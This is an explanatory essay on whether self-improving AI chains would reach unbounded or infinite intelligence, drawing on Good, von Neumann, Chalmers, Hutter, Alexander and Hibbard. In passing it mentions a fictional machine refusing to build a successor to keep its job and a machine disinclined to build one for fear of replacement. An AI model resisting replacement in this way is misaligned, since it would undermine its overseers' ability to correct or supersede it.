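# Whether self-improving machines would reach unlimited or infinite intelligence

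## What is the argument that smarter machines would build ever smarter machines?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this process could quickly carry machine intelligence far beyond the human level. They call this rapid rise an intelligence explosion. Whether the rise would ever stop, and at what level, is a separate question, and the terms commonly used to describe its extent ("unlimited", "infinite", "the greatest possible") have different meanings.

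The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that discussion of the idea had mostly taken place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. More recently, the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having an AI system design its own successor. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so what he calls recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion.

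### Good's explosion

The statistician Irving John Good gave the standard statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the intelligence of man "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often leave out that condition.

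Because Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, it must surpass engineers at engineering, and he needs no separate premise about its skill at design. This definition makes his starting point very demanding, though he did not think so. A critic, B. V. Bowden, had said on British television in 1962 that nobody had reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He also thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. That it didn't suggests he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it isn't evidence against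 his conditional claim about what would follow once somebody had built it.

Good had been working towards the passage for some years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already describes a machine that is "good enough" designing a better one, followed by an "explosion". In Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at many times the expense one with that of a baby, and then, for a further small percentage, "the baby Newton and better". After educating this machine, they explain to it how they built it, and then have it design a bigger and much more economical successor. In a note to that essay, Good defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. This definition uses the history of science as its benchmark and is quite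 modest beside some later uses of the word.

The 1962 essay also considers a low "ceiling" to the intelligence of machines. Under it, machines would retrieve information, translate languages and write music at great speed, but most of the results would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Good calls it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, meaning that machines would probably not get stuck below human genius. The remark is easy to misread as a forecast of intelligence without limit, but it is compatible with a limit somewhere far above genius.

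In both essays, Good considered the objection that a machine might decline to build its replacement. In the second, he raised it through a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself instead, by growing larger or acquiring new equipment. This is why definitions of recursive self-improvement usually cover both a machine that changes itself and a machine that builds another.

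Good never claims that the process goes on forever. Ord points out that even the repetition, in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, is only implicit in the famous passage. Good's stated conclusion is that machines leave human intelligence far behind, which would be true even if the chain reached a thousand times the human level and then stopped.

### Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

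An older doubt about this idea is that a maker must contain more than the thing it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann set out this doubt, and then answered it, in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. If one automaton (a self-operating machine) can build another, the parent must hold a complete description of its offspring, as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out. Complexity should therefore drop with every generation. Yet living things reproduce without becoming less complex, and over long periods of evolution their complexity has increased.

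His solution was a design on paper, set in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. Machine A builds whatever a set of instructions describes. Machine B copies instructions without carrying them out. A controller, C, runs A and B in turn, puts the new copy of the instructions into the newly built machine and releases it. When the combination of A, B and C is given a description of itself, it builds a second A, B and C and passes on a copy of the description, so the offspring can do the same. The design is not circular, because the designer can specify all three components in full before writing the description. The instructions are used twice, once as a plan for A to follow and once as a string of symbols for B to copy.

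The same scheme also lets an automaton build offspring with a part that it lacks itself. In lectures of December 1949, which appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann adds a further device, D, to the description. A parent without D then produces offspring that have it, and they inherit the longer description too. He concluded more generally that automata below a certain critical size can only make things simpler than themselves, so building is "degenerative". Above that size it can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but said he had no good estimate. By complexity, or "complication", he meant how involved an object's purposive operations are, not how intricate its structure is, so his notion is close to capability.

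Von Neumann's scheme shows that a machine can, in principle, build something more complex than itself. It gives much less support to the claim that machines would actually go on to build ever more complex ones. The offspring's added complexity comes from the instructions, and von Neumann said that a larger and more complex product presumably needs still larger instructions. In his scheme, D is either supplied from outside or produced by a random change to the description, and he noted that most random changes are lethal. Good's machine has to think of D by itself. In a later manuscript, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann listed among his main questions whether automata building automata can progress from simpler types to increasingly complicated ones. He promised definite answers on construction and self-reproduction, but not on evolution, because that question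 needed a clearer formulation, above all of what "efficiency" would mean.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers laid out the most careful version of the argument in numbered premises. He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, as artificial intelligence far beyond the most intelligent human. He suggests that AI++ should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, both of which he intended as conservative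 figures.

The key step in the argument is from AI+ to AI++. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, with the old one in place of the human designers. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

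This reasoning assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers openly makes this assumption, proceeding as if some measure assigned a value to every system, though he grants that a critic might deny that any single property deserves to be called intelligence. He also stipulates that only behaviour counts for this purpose, so the argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious or really understand anything. The kind of measure needed depends on the conclusion. A ranking is enough to say that each machine is more intelligent than the last, but the comparison with the mouse also needs some notion of distance, and talk of infinite intelligence makes sense only with a scale that continues past every finite value.

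The argument also assumes that greater intelligence brings greater skill at design. This is true by definition of Good's machine, but an AI+ in Chalmers's sense is only more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and it could conceivably be brilliant at most things and mediocre at AI research. The link also has to be strict: a more intelligent designer must always be able to build a more intelligent best machine. This could fail if there were a most intelligent possible machine. A designer just below that level might already be able to build it, and the machine it built could do no better, despite being more intelligent than its designer. The argument therefore assumes that a more intelligent machine is always possible, which is the point at issue for anyone asking where the chain ends. It also leaves open how large each gain would be. Chalmers addresses this with a separate thesis,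 that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design.

The last assumption is that machines do what they are able to do. Chalmers handles it with the phrase "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A machine that won't build a successor because it fears being replaced is a case of disinclination. He does not count everything that might stop the process as a defeater, since that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He admits in a footnote that the boundary is blurry. A shortage of resources might count as an unfavourable circumstance that blocks a capacity, or it might mean that the capacity was never there. This distinction matters for a machine that has excellent plans for a successor but no factory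 to build it in.

Even if every premise of the numbered argument is granted, the conclusion is only that there will be AI++, which is as far beyond a human genius as a human genius is beyond a mouse. That distance is finite, and the argument doesn't require the machines to go further.

### Four outcomes

Suppose some agreed test gives every machine a score. A chain of machines is *bounded* if there is some finite score that no machine in it ever passes. For example, the machines might score 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine beats its predecessor, but none gets past 200. A chain is *unbounded* if it eventually passes every finite score, as it would if each machine scored ten points more than the last. Even in an unbounded chain, each machine's score is finite.

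The other two words describe a single machine or a single moment. A machine would be *infinite* in intelligence if its score exceeded every finite number, and no machine in either of the two chains above does. A machine is *maximal* if no possible machine is more intelligent, which does not require infinite intelligence. For example, a child can learn in an afternoon to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and is then maximal at that game because nobody could play it better.

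Good's conclusion is compatible with all four outcomes, which can overlap. A bounded chain might end at a maximal machine, or it might level off well short of one because the designers ran out of ideas. In everyday use, "unlimited" can describe either an unbounded chain or an infinite machine, and this ambiguity causes much of the confusion about the intelligence explosion.

### Who has claimed infinity?

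In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rapidly increases far beyond the human level, from an "intelligence singularity", which is infinite intelligence in finite time. He thinks the laws of physics will likely prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he adds that present computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computing material would come reasonably close to one.

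Chalmers also describes a "very strict" sense of "singularity", a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. This sense combines Good's argument with the idea of a speed explosion, in which faster machines shorten each round of design. He too says that physics prevents this, and for the rest of his paper he uses the word in a moderate sense that requires only Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

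The accusation that believers expect infinite intelligence comes from a critic, Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm handheld computer. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies from the forum LessWrong, quotes him from a set of comments titled *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity*. Hawkins describes the idea as exponential growth leading to "a singularity of infinite (or at least extremely large) intelligence", and calls it naive about what intelligence is. He compares it to a computer able to design faster computers, which he says would not lead to infinitely fast computers, or even to computers faster than anything people could ever build. Such a machine might speed up improvement for a while, but there are limits to how big computers can be and how fast they can run, and exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time.

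The analogy works well against infinite intelligence and against an unbounded chain of smarter machines, but less well against Good's claim that machines would leave people far behind. Machines and people might well face the same final limit on computing speed, so that people, given long enough, could build anything the machines could. But if the machines reached that limit in ten years and people needed ten thousand, the machines would be far ahead in the meantime. Hawkins's parenthetical "or at least extremely large" includes this possibility, but his analogy does not rule it out. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* concedes that physical limits exist but asserts, without a calculation, that they easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. Both sides therefore agree that there is a limit but disagree about how high it is.

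It is not clear that many people hold the view Hawkins criticizes. Writing in August 2026 about equations in which AI capability rises to infinity by a definite date, Ord says he is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen". This is only one researcher's impression, though it fits what Hutter and Chalmers wrote. Ord thinks people who use such equations typically expect them to stop matching reality before that date, perhaps because capability has a conceptual or practical upper limit. They can still find the equations useful because capability might grow by many orders of magnitude before it levels off.

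## What do the counting numbers show about the chain?

Every counting number (1, 2, 3 and so on) is followed by a larger one, just as every machine in the chain builds a smarter one. Mathematicians understand the counting numbers far better than anyone understands intelligent machines, so the numbers are a good test of the idea that the chain must reach infinite intelligence.

Suppose that machine 1 scores 1 on some agreed intelligence test, and that each machine builds a successor that scores 1 point more. Machine 2 scores 2, and machine 5,000 scores 5,000. No machine ever fails to build a successor, so the chain has no last member.

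### Every machine is finite, and none is the greatest

Mathematicians can prove claims about endless sequences by induction. They show that a claim holds for the first member, and that whenever it holds for one member, it also holds for the next. Induction shows that every machine in the chain has a finite score, however late it comes. Machine 1 scores 1, which is finite. Each later machine scores 1 more than the one before it, and adding 1 to a finite number gives another finite number.

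The proof also works backwards. If any machine had an infinite score, there would have to be a first one that did. It couldn't be machine 1, so it would have a builder with a finite score. But its own score would then be one more than a finite number, which is also finite, so no machine in the chain can have an infinite score. Even if each machine were a million times as intelligent as its builder, the scores would rise extremely fast but stay finite, because a million times a finite number is finite.

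The chain passes every finite level. Machine 1,000,000,001 scores more than a billion, for example, and a machine that exceeds any other finite level can be found the same way. There is also no greatest machine, because every machine has a successor that beats it. The chain is therefore unbounded, even though no machine in it is infinite.

An endless chain contains infinitely many machines, which probably causes some of the confusion, but the number of machines doesn't raise the score of any of them. If each machine takes at least a day to build, only finitely many exist on any given date, and the best of those has a finite score.

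### The mistake in the step to infinity

For every level in the chain above, some machine exceeds it, but no machine exceeds every level. The mistake is to infer "some machine exceeds every level" from "for every level, some machine exceeds it". The two sentences use nearly the same words, but "every" and "some" (which logicians call quantifiers) come in a different order.

A two-player game illustrates the difference. Anna names a machine and Ben names a level, and Anna wins if her machine exceeds his level. If Ben goes first, Anna can always win by picking a machine just above his level. But she always loses if she goes first, because Ben can name her machine's own score. Likewise, if time never ends, every day has a day after it, but no day comes after all the others.

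The inference works for any finite list of levels. Suppose Ben writes down a trillion levels in advance. Anna can find one machine that exceeds them all, since it only has to exceed the highest. A list of all the finite levels has no highest entry, so this method fails. The inference is tempting partly because most everyday reasoning about levels is about finite lists, where swapping the two words causes no errors.

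Mathematical shorthand can add to the confusion. A mathematician may say that the scores "tend to infinity", or that intelligence is "infinite in the limit". For a rising sequence like this one, both phrases mean only that the scores eventually pass every finite level, not that any machine has an infinite score.

### The first number after all the finite ones

The ordinal numbers continue the count past all the finite numbers. The first ordinal after the finite ones is omega, written ω. After it come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω · 2, the smallest ordinal above all of those, and much later ω². You can reach a new ordinal either by adding 1 to one you already have or by taking the smallest ordinal above an entire endless list.

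Adding 1 to an ordinal never gives omega. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) gives the short proof. If omega were one more than some ordinal, that ordinal would be smaller than omega and therefore finite, but one more than a finite number is still finite. So no machine in the chain has an intelligence of omega, since every machine after the first scores exactly one more than its builder. The chain also has no end, so omega can't be the score of a final machine.

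Omega isn't the greatest ordinal either. If someone produced a machine with an intelligence of ω, and it built a successor in the usual way, the successor would score ω + 1. Later machines would score ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, but none would reach ω · 2. So even an infinitely intelligent machine need not be the most intelligent possible, and a chain that begins with one has the same difficulty.

Ordinals can also describe short computer programs. Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, considers programs that print only other programs of the same kind, and gives each one the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs it prints. A program that stops at once and prints nothing gets 0. A program that prints that program gets 1, a program that prints the second one gets 2, and so on, with each new program wrapping one more print command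 around the last. A program only a line or two long can loop forever, printing each of these programs in turn. Its ordinal is omega, because it prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and every other finite number.

Wrapping one more print command around the previous program never produces the loop. The programmer has to notice the pattern and write all of it at once. Alexander conjectures that each leap of this sort, to omega and then to much larger ordinals, requires strictly greater intelligence than the leaps before it. His guess is informal, but it suggests that a machine would have to make such a leap to get out of a chain of single steps.

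### What the model assumes

The proofs are valid, so any doubt about applying them to real machines must be about their four assumptions. The counting numbers satisfy all four by construction.

The model works only if every machine has a successor. If machine 40 can't build anything better than itself, the chain has forty members and machine 40 is the greatest of them. Every counting number has a successor by definition, but nothing in the definition of a machine guarantees one, so Chalmers had to assume that a more intelligent machine is always possible.

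It also assumes that the steps have a fixed size. Without that, the chain could be bounded, like the earlier one whose gains halved at every step. It is the repeated gain of a full point, and not the mere existence of a successor, that carries the model past every finite level. (What counts as a full point depends on the scale, and a change of scale can turn equal steps into shrinking ones.)

The scale must have no top. Many tests have one, such as an exam with a highest mark of 100. The best-known formal measure of machine intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2006, also has one. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, a 2011 paper by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, describes a machine's score on this measure as a weighted sum of its rewards across all computable environments, with weights that keep the total between zero and one. A chain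 could not keep gaining a whole point at every step on that scale.

The last assumption is that any two machines can be compared, but such comparisons can form a circle. Suppose three machines take three tests. In chess, C beats B and B beats A. In proving theorems, A beats C and C beats B. In engineering, B beats A and A beats C. If the machine that wins most of the tests counts as more intelligent, then B is more intelligent than A, C is more intelligent than B, and A is more intelligent than C. A chain could go round this circle forever, with every machine more intelligent than its builder by this measure, and make no progress.

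Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats each environment as a voter on which of two machines, if either, is more intelligent. The technical work is in deciding which groups of voters are enough to win. Alexander and Hibbard later used the same device to compare how fast functions grow. In that work they ruled out circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by requiring that the voters common to any two winning groups also form a winning group. This would be an odd rule for a real election, because if one party won this year and another won next year, the people who switched from the first to the second would be enough to decide the year after. With infinitely many voters, some voting rules satisfy it without making any one voter a dictator, but logicians have shown that nobody can write one down explicitly. Alexander doubts that machines can really be ranked in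 a single order of intelligence, and defends his scores as a useful simplification, as one might defend IQ.

### Must the chain overtake every possible machine?

Passing every finite level means overtaking every possible machine only if every possible machine has a finite score. Alexander considers an endless sequence of agents, meaning systems that act or know things, in which each agent is significantly more intelligent than the last. The question is whether, for any other agent, some member of the sequence must eventually be more intelligent than that agent.

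If scores are counting numbers, the chain must eventually pass the other agent, because each step gains at least 1 point. If the other agent scores 5,000, for example, the chain will be past it after 5,000 steps. The same is true of scores with decimals, provided "significantly more intelligent" means at least one point more. By the Archimedean property, enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any target, however large.

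Alexander objects that this answer comes entirely from the numbers and has nothing to do with intelligence. Anyone who gives every possible agent a counting number as its score has assumed, before examining any agent, that none stands above an endless series of significant improvements. That assumption may be correct, but the arithmetic isn't evidence for it.

His counterexample is a master agent that designs an endless sequence of sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last. The master deliberately keeps every one of them less intelligent than itself. Counting numbers can't describe all their levels of intelligence, but ordinals can, with the sub-agents at 1, 2, 3 and so on and the master at omega.

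The example assumes a lot. To leave room for the chain, the master must already be infinitely many significant improvements above its first sub-agent. Someone who doubts that any agent could be like that will not be persuaded by a story about one. Alexander claims only that he sees no reason why the answer to his question must be yes, at least for idealized agents with unlimited time. Alexander and Hibbard find it plausible that such an agent exists, and add that if it doesn't, this is not obvious and would take real work to show. I think the example can do little more than shift the burden of proof, so the question remains open.

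The same pattern has uncontroversial examples outside intelligence, however. In the sequence of functions n, n², n³ and so on, each function eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the one before, and 2ⁿ eventually outgrows them all. Alexander and Hibbard prove that ordinary numbers can't score growth rates properly. Suppose that faster-growing functions always got higher scores, and that the scores had no upper bound. Then one could pick a function scoring above 1, another scoring above 2, and so on, and make a new function by adding together more and more of them as n increases. The new function outgrows every function in the list, so its score would have to exceed every counting number, which is impossible for an ordinary number.

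Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, generalizes the Archimedean property to things other than numbers and argues that ordinary numbers can't accurately measure any structure that lacks it. This applies to intelligence only if intelligence lacks the property. A later paper, *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, gives a small piece of evidence that it does. In one version of the Legg–Hutter measure, certain agents all score exactly 0 even though some of them outperform others in a certain sense.

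### Hibbard's ladder

Hibbard proposed a measure that does give agents counting numbers. He was dissatisfied with the Legg–Hutter measure because it gives most of its weight to simple environments and counts rewards from the first moment, before an agent has had time to learn. His measure uses a game between the agent being tested, called the predictor, and an opponent called an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor passes against an evader if it wins every round after some finite number of rounds.

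An evader with more computing time can be harder to predict, so Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by how much time they use. He suggests low limits for the first levels. At level 50, for example, an evader must eventually use fewer than 50 steps of computation per round, and at level 150 it may use up to about 50 steps multiplied by the number of the round. Higher levels extend the limits through all the "primitive recursive" functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute with loops whose length it fixes before each loop begins. These include nearly every function used in practice, and some that grow extremely fast. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against every evader.

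Alexander and Hibbard explain how to build a predictor that can beat a whole level of evaders, which are programs designed to fool it. The predictor uses a numbered list of all possible programs. In round 10, it runs each of the first ten for as long as the level's time limit allows and discards any that would have behaved differently from the evader so far. It then predicts whatever the earliest surviving program does next. In round 11, it does the same with the first eleven, and so on. The evader is also somewhere on the list, perhaps at number 700. Each of the 699 programs before it can cause at most one wrong prediction, because the predictor then discards that program. After finitely many mistakes, the predictor is always right.

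A score on this ladder measures skill at one game, and an agent could be brilliant at other things and poor at this one. Alexander and Hibbard admit this, and point out that one could also rank machines by their chess ratings. They prefer the prediction game partly because it has no ceiling. They also warn that a gain of one level is a poor guide to how much harder the new opponents are. No general procedure can compute a predictor's score, or even determine which of two predictors scores higher. For any program, one can write a predictor that plays badly until the program halts and well from then on. A procedure that compared this predictor's score with a bad predictor's would reveal whether the program halts, and no procedure can do that for all programs. So even when two machines have a definite order, a machine might have no way to check that its successor scores higher.

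### Programs that climb the whole ladder

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) compares a measure of intelligence to a ladder. A ladder with a top rung is a poor measure if many agents can reach the top, because it can't distinguish those that get there easily from those that barely manage it. An endless ladder has the same fault if some agents can climb as high as they like. On a good ladder, every agent has some rung it can't reach. By this standard Hibbard's ladder is too short, even though it has infinitely many rungs, because many possible agents can climb all of it. Hibbard's original definition doesn't specify a score for these agents, but he describes others as having "finite intelligence", and Alexander and Hibbard explicitly give them the implied score of infinity.

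Changing one detail of the predictor above produces such an agent. Its time limit now grows each round, so it uses slightly more time than level 10 allows in round 10, slightly more than level 11 allows in round 11, and so on. At first, it may not have enough time to simulate an evader from level 500. But from round 500 onwards it has more time than level 500 allows, so it can keep up once the evader settles within that level's limit. The same is true for every other level, so this predictor passes at all of them and its intelligence on Hibbard's measure is infinite.

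Yet this predictor is a finite program, perhaps a few pages long, and it finishes every round after finitely many steps. It would be hopelessly impractical, because Hibbard proves that any predictor whose computing time stays within a primitive recursive limit has a finite score. For any such limit, then, this predictor must eventually spend longer on some round than the limit allows. An evader with enough time can still beat it by running a copy of it to find its next choice and then choosing the opposite. Alexander and Hibbard note that for any predictor, it is easy to make another that passes against all the same evaders and at least one more. So two programs can both score infinity while one is plainly better than the other.

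The program also provides a worked case of Alexander's master agent. The predictors built for level 1, level 2, level 3 and so on each have a finite score, and their scores eventually pass any given level, as in the counting-number model. The program exceeds every level, and none of the predictors ever reaches it. The same is true if each predictor in the sequence skips ahead by as many levels as one likes, so the result holds even if a gain of one level is too small to count as significant.

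Alexander suggested extending the ladder with rungs numbered by infinite ordinals, and Alexander and Hibbard worked out versions of this. Some predictors that scored infinity on the original ladder then get a specific ordinal, which is more informative. But on any particular ladder of this kind, all sufficiently intelligent predictors still score infinity.

Alexander's own measure avoids the problem by using the programs that print programs. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above all those whose programs it can recognize as the right kind. No agent can reach every ordinal on this scale, because no program can print exactly the programs of that kind. If one did, it would be of that kind itself and would have to print itself, so its ordinal would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. (He also uses this measure to argue that an idealized machine working alone can't knowingly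 build one that scores higher.) But the first infinite ordinal, omega, comes very early on the scale. A student who writes the short loop program and understands what it prints has already named omega, so an infinite score would be unremarkable.

Hibbard gives a second version of his measure, in which no machine with a finite memory can score infinity. He sorts evaders by their number of internal states instead of by computing time. For any number of states, there is a machine that learns to predict every evader with that many states, and a larger evader that defeats it. He considers this version more realistic because, according to current physics, the universe contains only a finite amount of information. Any machine people could build would then have a finite score, although the scores of possible machines would still have no upper limit.

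## If every machine is smarter than the last, must intelligence grow without limit?

Intelligence need not grow without limit. If each gain is half the previous one, intelligence keeps rising forever but stays below a fixed level, which can be quite modest.

Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, with each gain half the size of the last. Suppose people score 100. They build a machine that scores 110, which builds one that scores 115.5, and the next two score about 118.4 and 119.9. The tenth machine scores about 121.35, and the infinitely many machines after it add less than 0.03 of a point in total. The scores therefore stay below 122, although every machine is smarter than its builder.

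The final multiple, 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on, has a ceiling. For any positive number x, 1 + x is less than e to the power x (where e is about 2.718), so the product stays below e to the power (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …). That sum never passes 0.2, because each new term covers half the remaining distance to 0.2. The product therefore stays below e to the power 0.2, which is about 1.22. Multiplying out the terms gives about 1.2137.

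### Shrinking gains without a ceiling

Some shrinking gains do add up to more than any finite level. Suppose the first machine gains 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme proved that this total grows without limit by putting the gains into groups. The gains 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because neither is smaller than 1/4. The next four gains, from 1/5 to 1/8, also add up to more than 1/2, because none is smaller than 1/8. So do the next eight, and the sixteen after that. Each group needs twice as many machines as the one before, but there is always another group, and enough halves add up to more than any number.

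This chain is extremely slow. It passes 5 points at the 83rd machine, 10 at the 12,367th, and 20 at the 272,400,600th. At one new machine a day, it would pass 10 points after about 34 years and 20 points after about 746,000 years.

A bounded chain can look almost the same as an unbounded one for a very long time. Suppose we raise 2, 3, 4 and so on to the power 1.01 before dividing, so that the second gain is about 0.497 instead of 0.5, and the third is about 0.330 instead of 0.333. The total now never passes 100.6, yet after 12,367 machines it is 9.57, close to the unbounded chain's 10 points. So we can't tell from a record of past gains, however long, whether a chain is bounded. We would need to know why the gains are shrinking and whether the cause will persist.

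Growth with diminishing returns can therefore still be unbounded. Ord notes that in the standard economic models where new ideas get harder to find, this difficulty alone can never stop growth. He attributes this to the models' simple formulas, since more flexible equations can easily level off.

An unbounded chain can also be too slow to count as an explosion. In a symposium on Chalmers's paper, the economist Robin Hanson argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would make people arbitrarily intelligent anyway, so Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant. Chalmers replied in 2012 that Hanson had ignored the timing. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in 300 years.

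### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument has to exclude chains like the one with halving gains. He defines δ (delta) as the difference in intelligence between the first machine above human level and its creator, and counts one system as "significantly" more intelligent than another only if the difference is at least δ. Every machine in his sequence must be significantly more intelligent than its creator, so the gains can't shrink towards nothing.

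That definition doesn't show that anyone could build such a sequence. For this, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose again that people score 100 and the best machine they can build scores 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, the best machine it can build must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can build, so it scores at least 121. The next scores at least 133.1. The 49th scores more than 100 times the human level, which Chalmers gives as an example of a multiple that might count as superintelligence.

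The thesis fails for the first machine in the halving chain. That machine scores 110, so it is 10% more intelligent than people, but the best machine it can build scores 115.5, only 5% better than the best that people can build.

If the proportionality thesis held forever, intelligence would grow without limit. Chalmers allows that one might reasonably doubt that it holds "all the way to infinity", but his argument only requires it to hold for one class of machines, over enough generations to reach superintelligence (he suggests a hundred as an example). After that, the gains could start halving and intelligence could level off, so his argument is compatible with a ceiling.

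He also restates the argument in terms of two specific abilities, for readers who doubt that there is any such thing as intelligence. A machine with more of the first ability, G, can build machines with proportionately more G. Programming ability might be like this. The second, H, is an ability that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. If G keeps growing this way indefinitely, it passes every level. H then does the same, provided that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it.

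That last condition fails if H has a ceiling. Suppose H is the share of patients whom a machine diagnoses correctly. Better programming might raise H from 80% to 99%, but could never raise it above 100%. Programming ability could then grow without limit along the chain of machines while diagnostic accuracy remained bounded.

### Why the gains might shrink

Chalmers gives three reasons why the proportionality thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish as in the halving chain, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

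He accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think that people are close to the limit. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks machines can't get far beyond people, but it doesn't show that the chain is unbounded, because the limit could be a long way above us.

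David Chalmers calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle". He answers that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain much larger than 10%. Even among people, he says, small differences in ability can have very large effects. He compares the mathematician Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

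The Turing example makes it plausible that small differences between designers can matter a great deal, but it is poor evidence about how quickly it gets harder to build minds smarter than one's own. It compares a computer with no computer, so it gives no ratio to compare with the ratio of Turing's intelligence to an average person's. Turing also relied on other people's discoveries, and the computers of his time were much less intelligent than he was.

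Another worry is that a chain might get stuck because no small change to its best machine would improve it. Chalmers compares this to a climber on a low hill, who can't reach a higher one by always walking uphill. He thinks this is unlikely to be a serious problem, because there are so many ways to change an intelligent system. Designers can also switch to a promising design that is quite different, instead of making only small changes. Such switches could be important because, as Ord points out, even the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best machine that could run on the same amount of computing. Gains might therefore shrink as machines approach the limit of what neural networks can do, until somebody finds a different method that makes large gains possible again. Whether the chain as a whole is bounded would then depend on how many such methods there are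 and how much each adds.

Chalmers later reported an argument from a teacher in one of his audiences that bears on whether more intelligent systems are better designers. If we trained a "superteacher", someone who teaches better than any existing teacher, that person could train even better teachers, since teaching people to teach is itself teaching. The result would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers finds it far from clear that the proportionality thesis applies to teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can say that designing AI is different, but they have to explain why. One possible difference is that a designer can replace every part of a machine, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

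### What the critics said

In the symposium paper *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) objected that the argument was unsound, because a series of increases approaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the minimum step δ. McDermott's arithmetic is correct, but Chalmers's definitions do exclude such a series. As Chalmers acknowledges, the doubt then applies to the premise that a machine can always build a significantly more intelligent successor.

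McDermott also objected that no method of improving machines can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument needs an extendible method only for the step in which people go from human-level machines to slightly better ones. After that, he expects more intelligent machines to find new methods.

In the same reply, Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on. He also argued that machines could go far beyond people even if their designs were close to the best possible. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. A chain of machines could therefore be near the limit of design quality while still becoming enormously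 faster.

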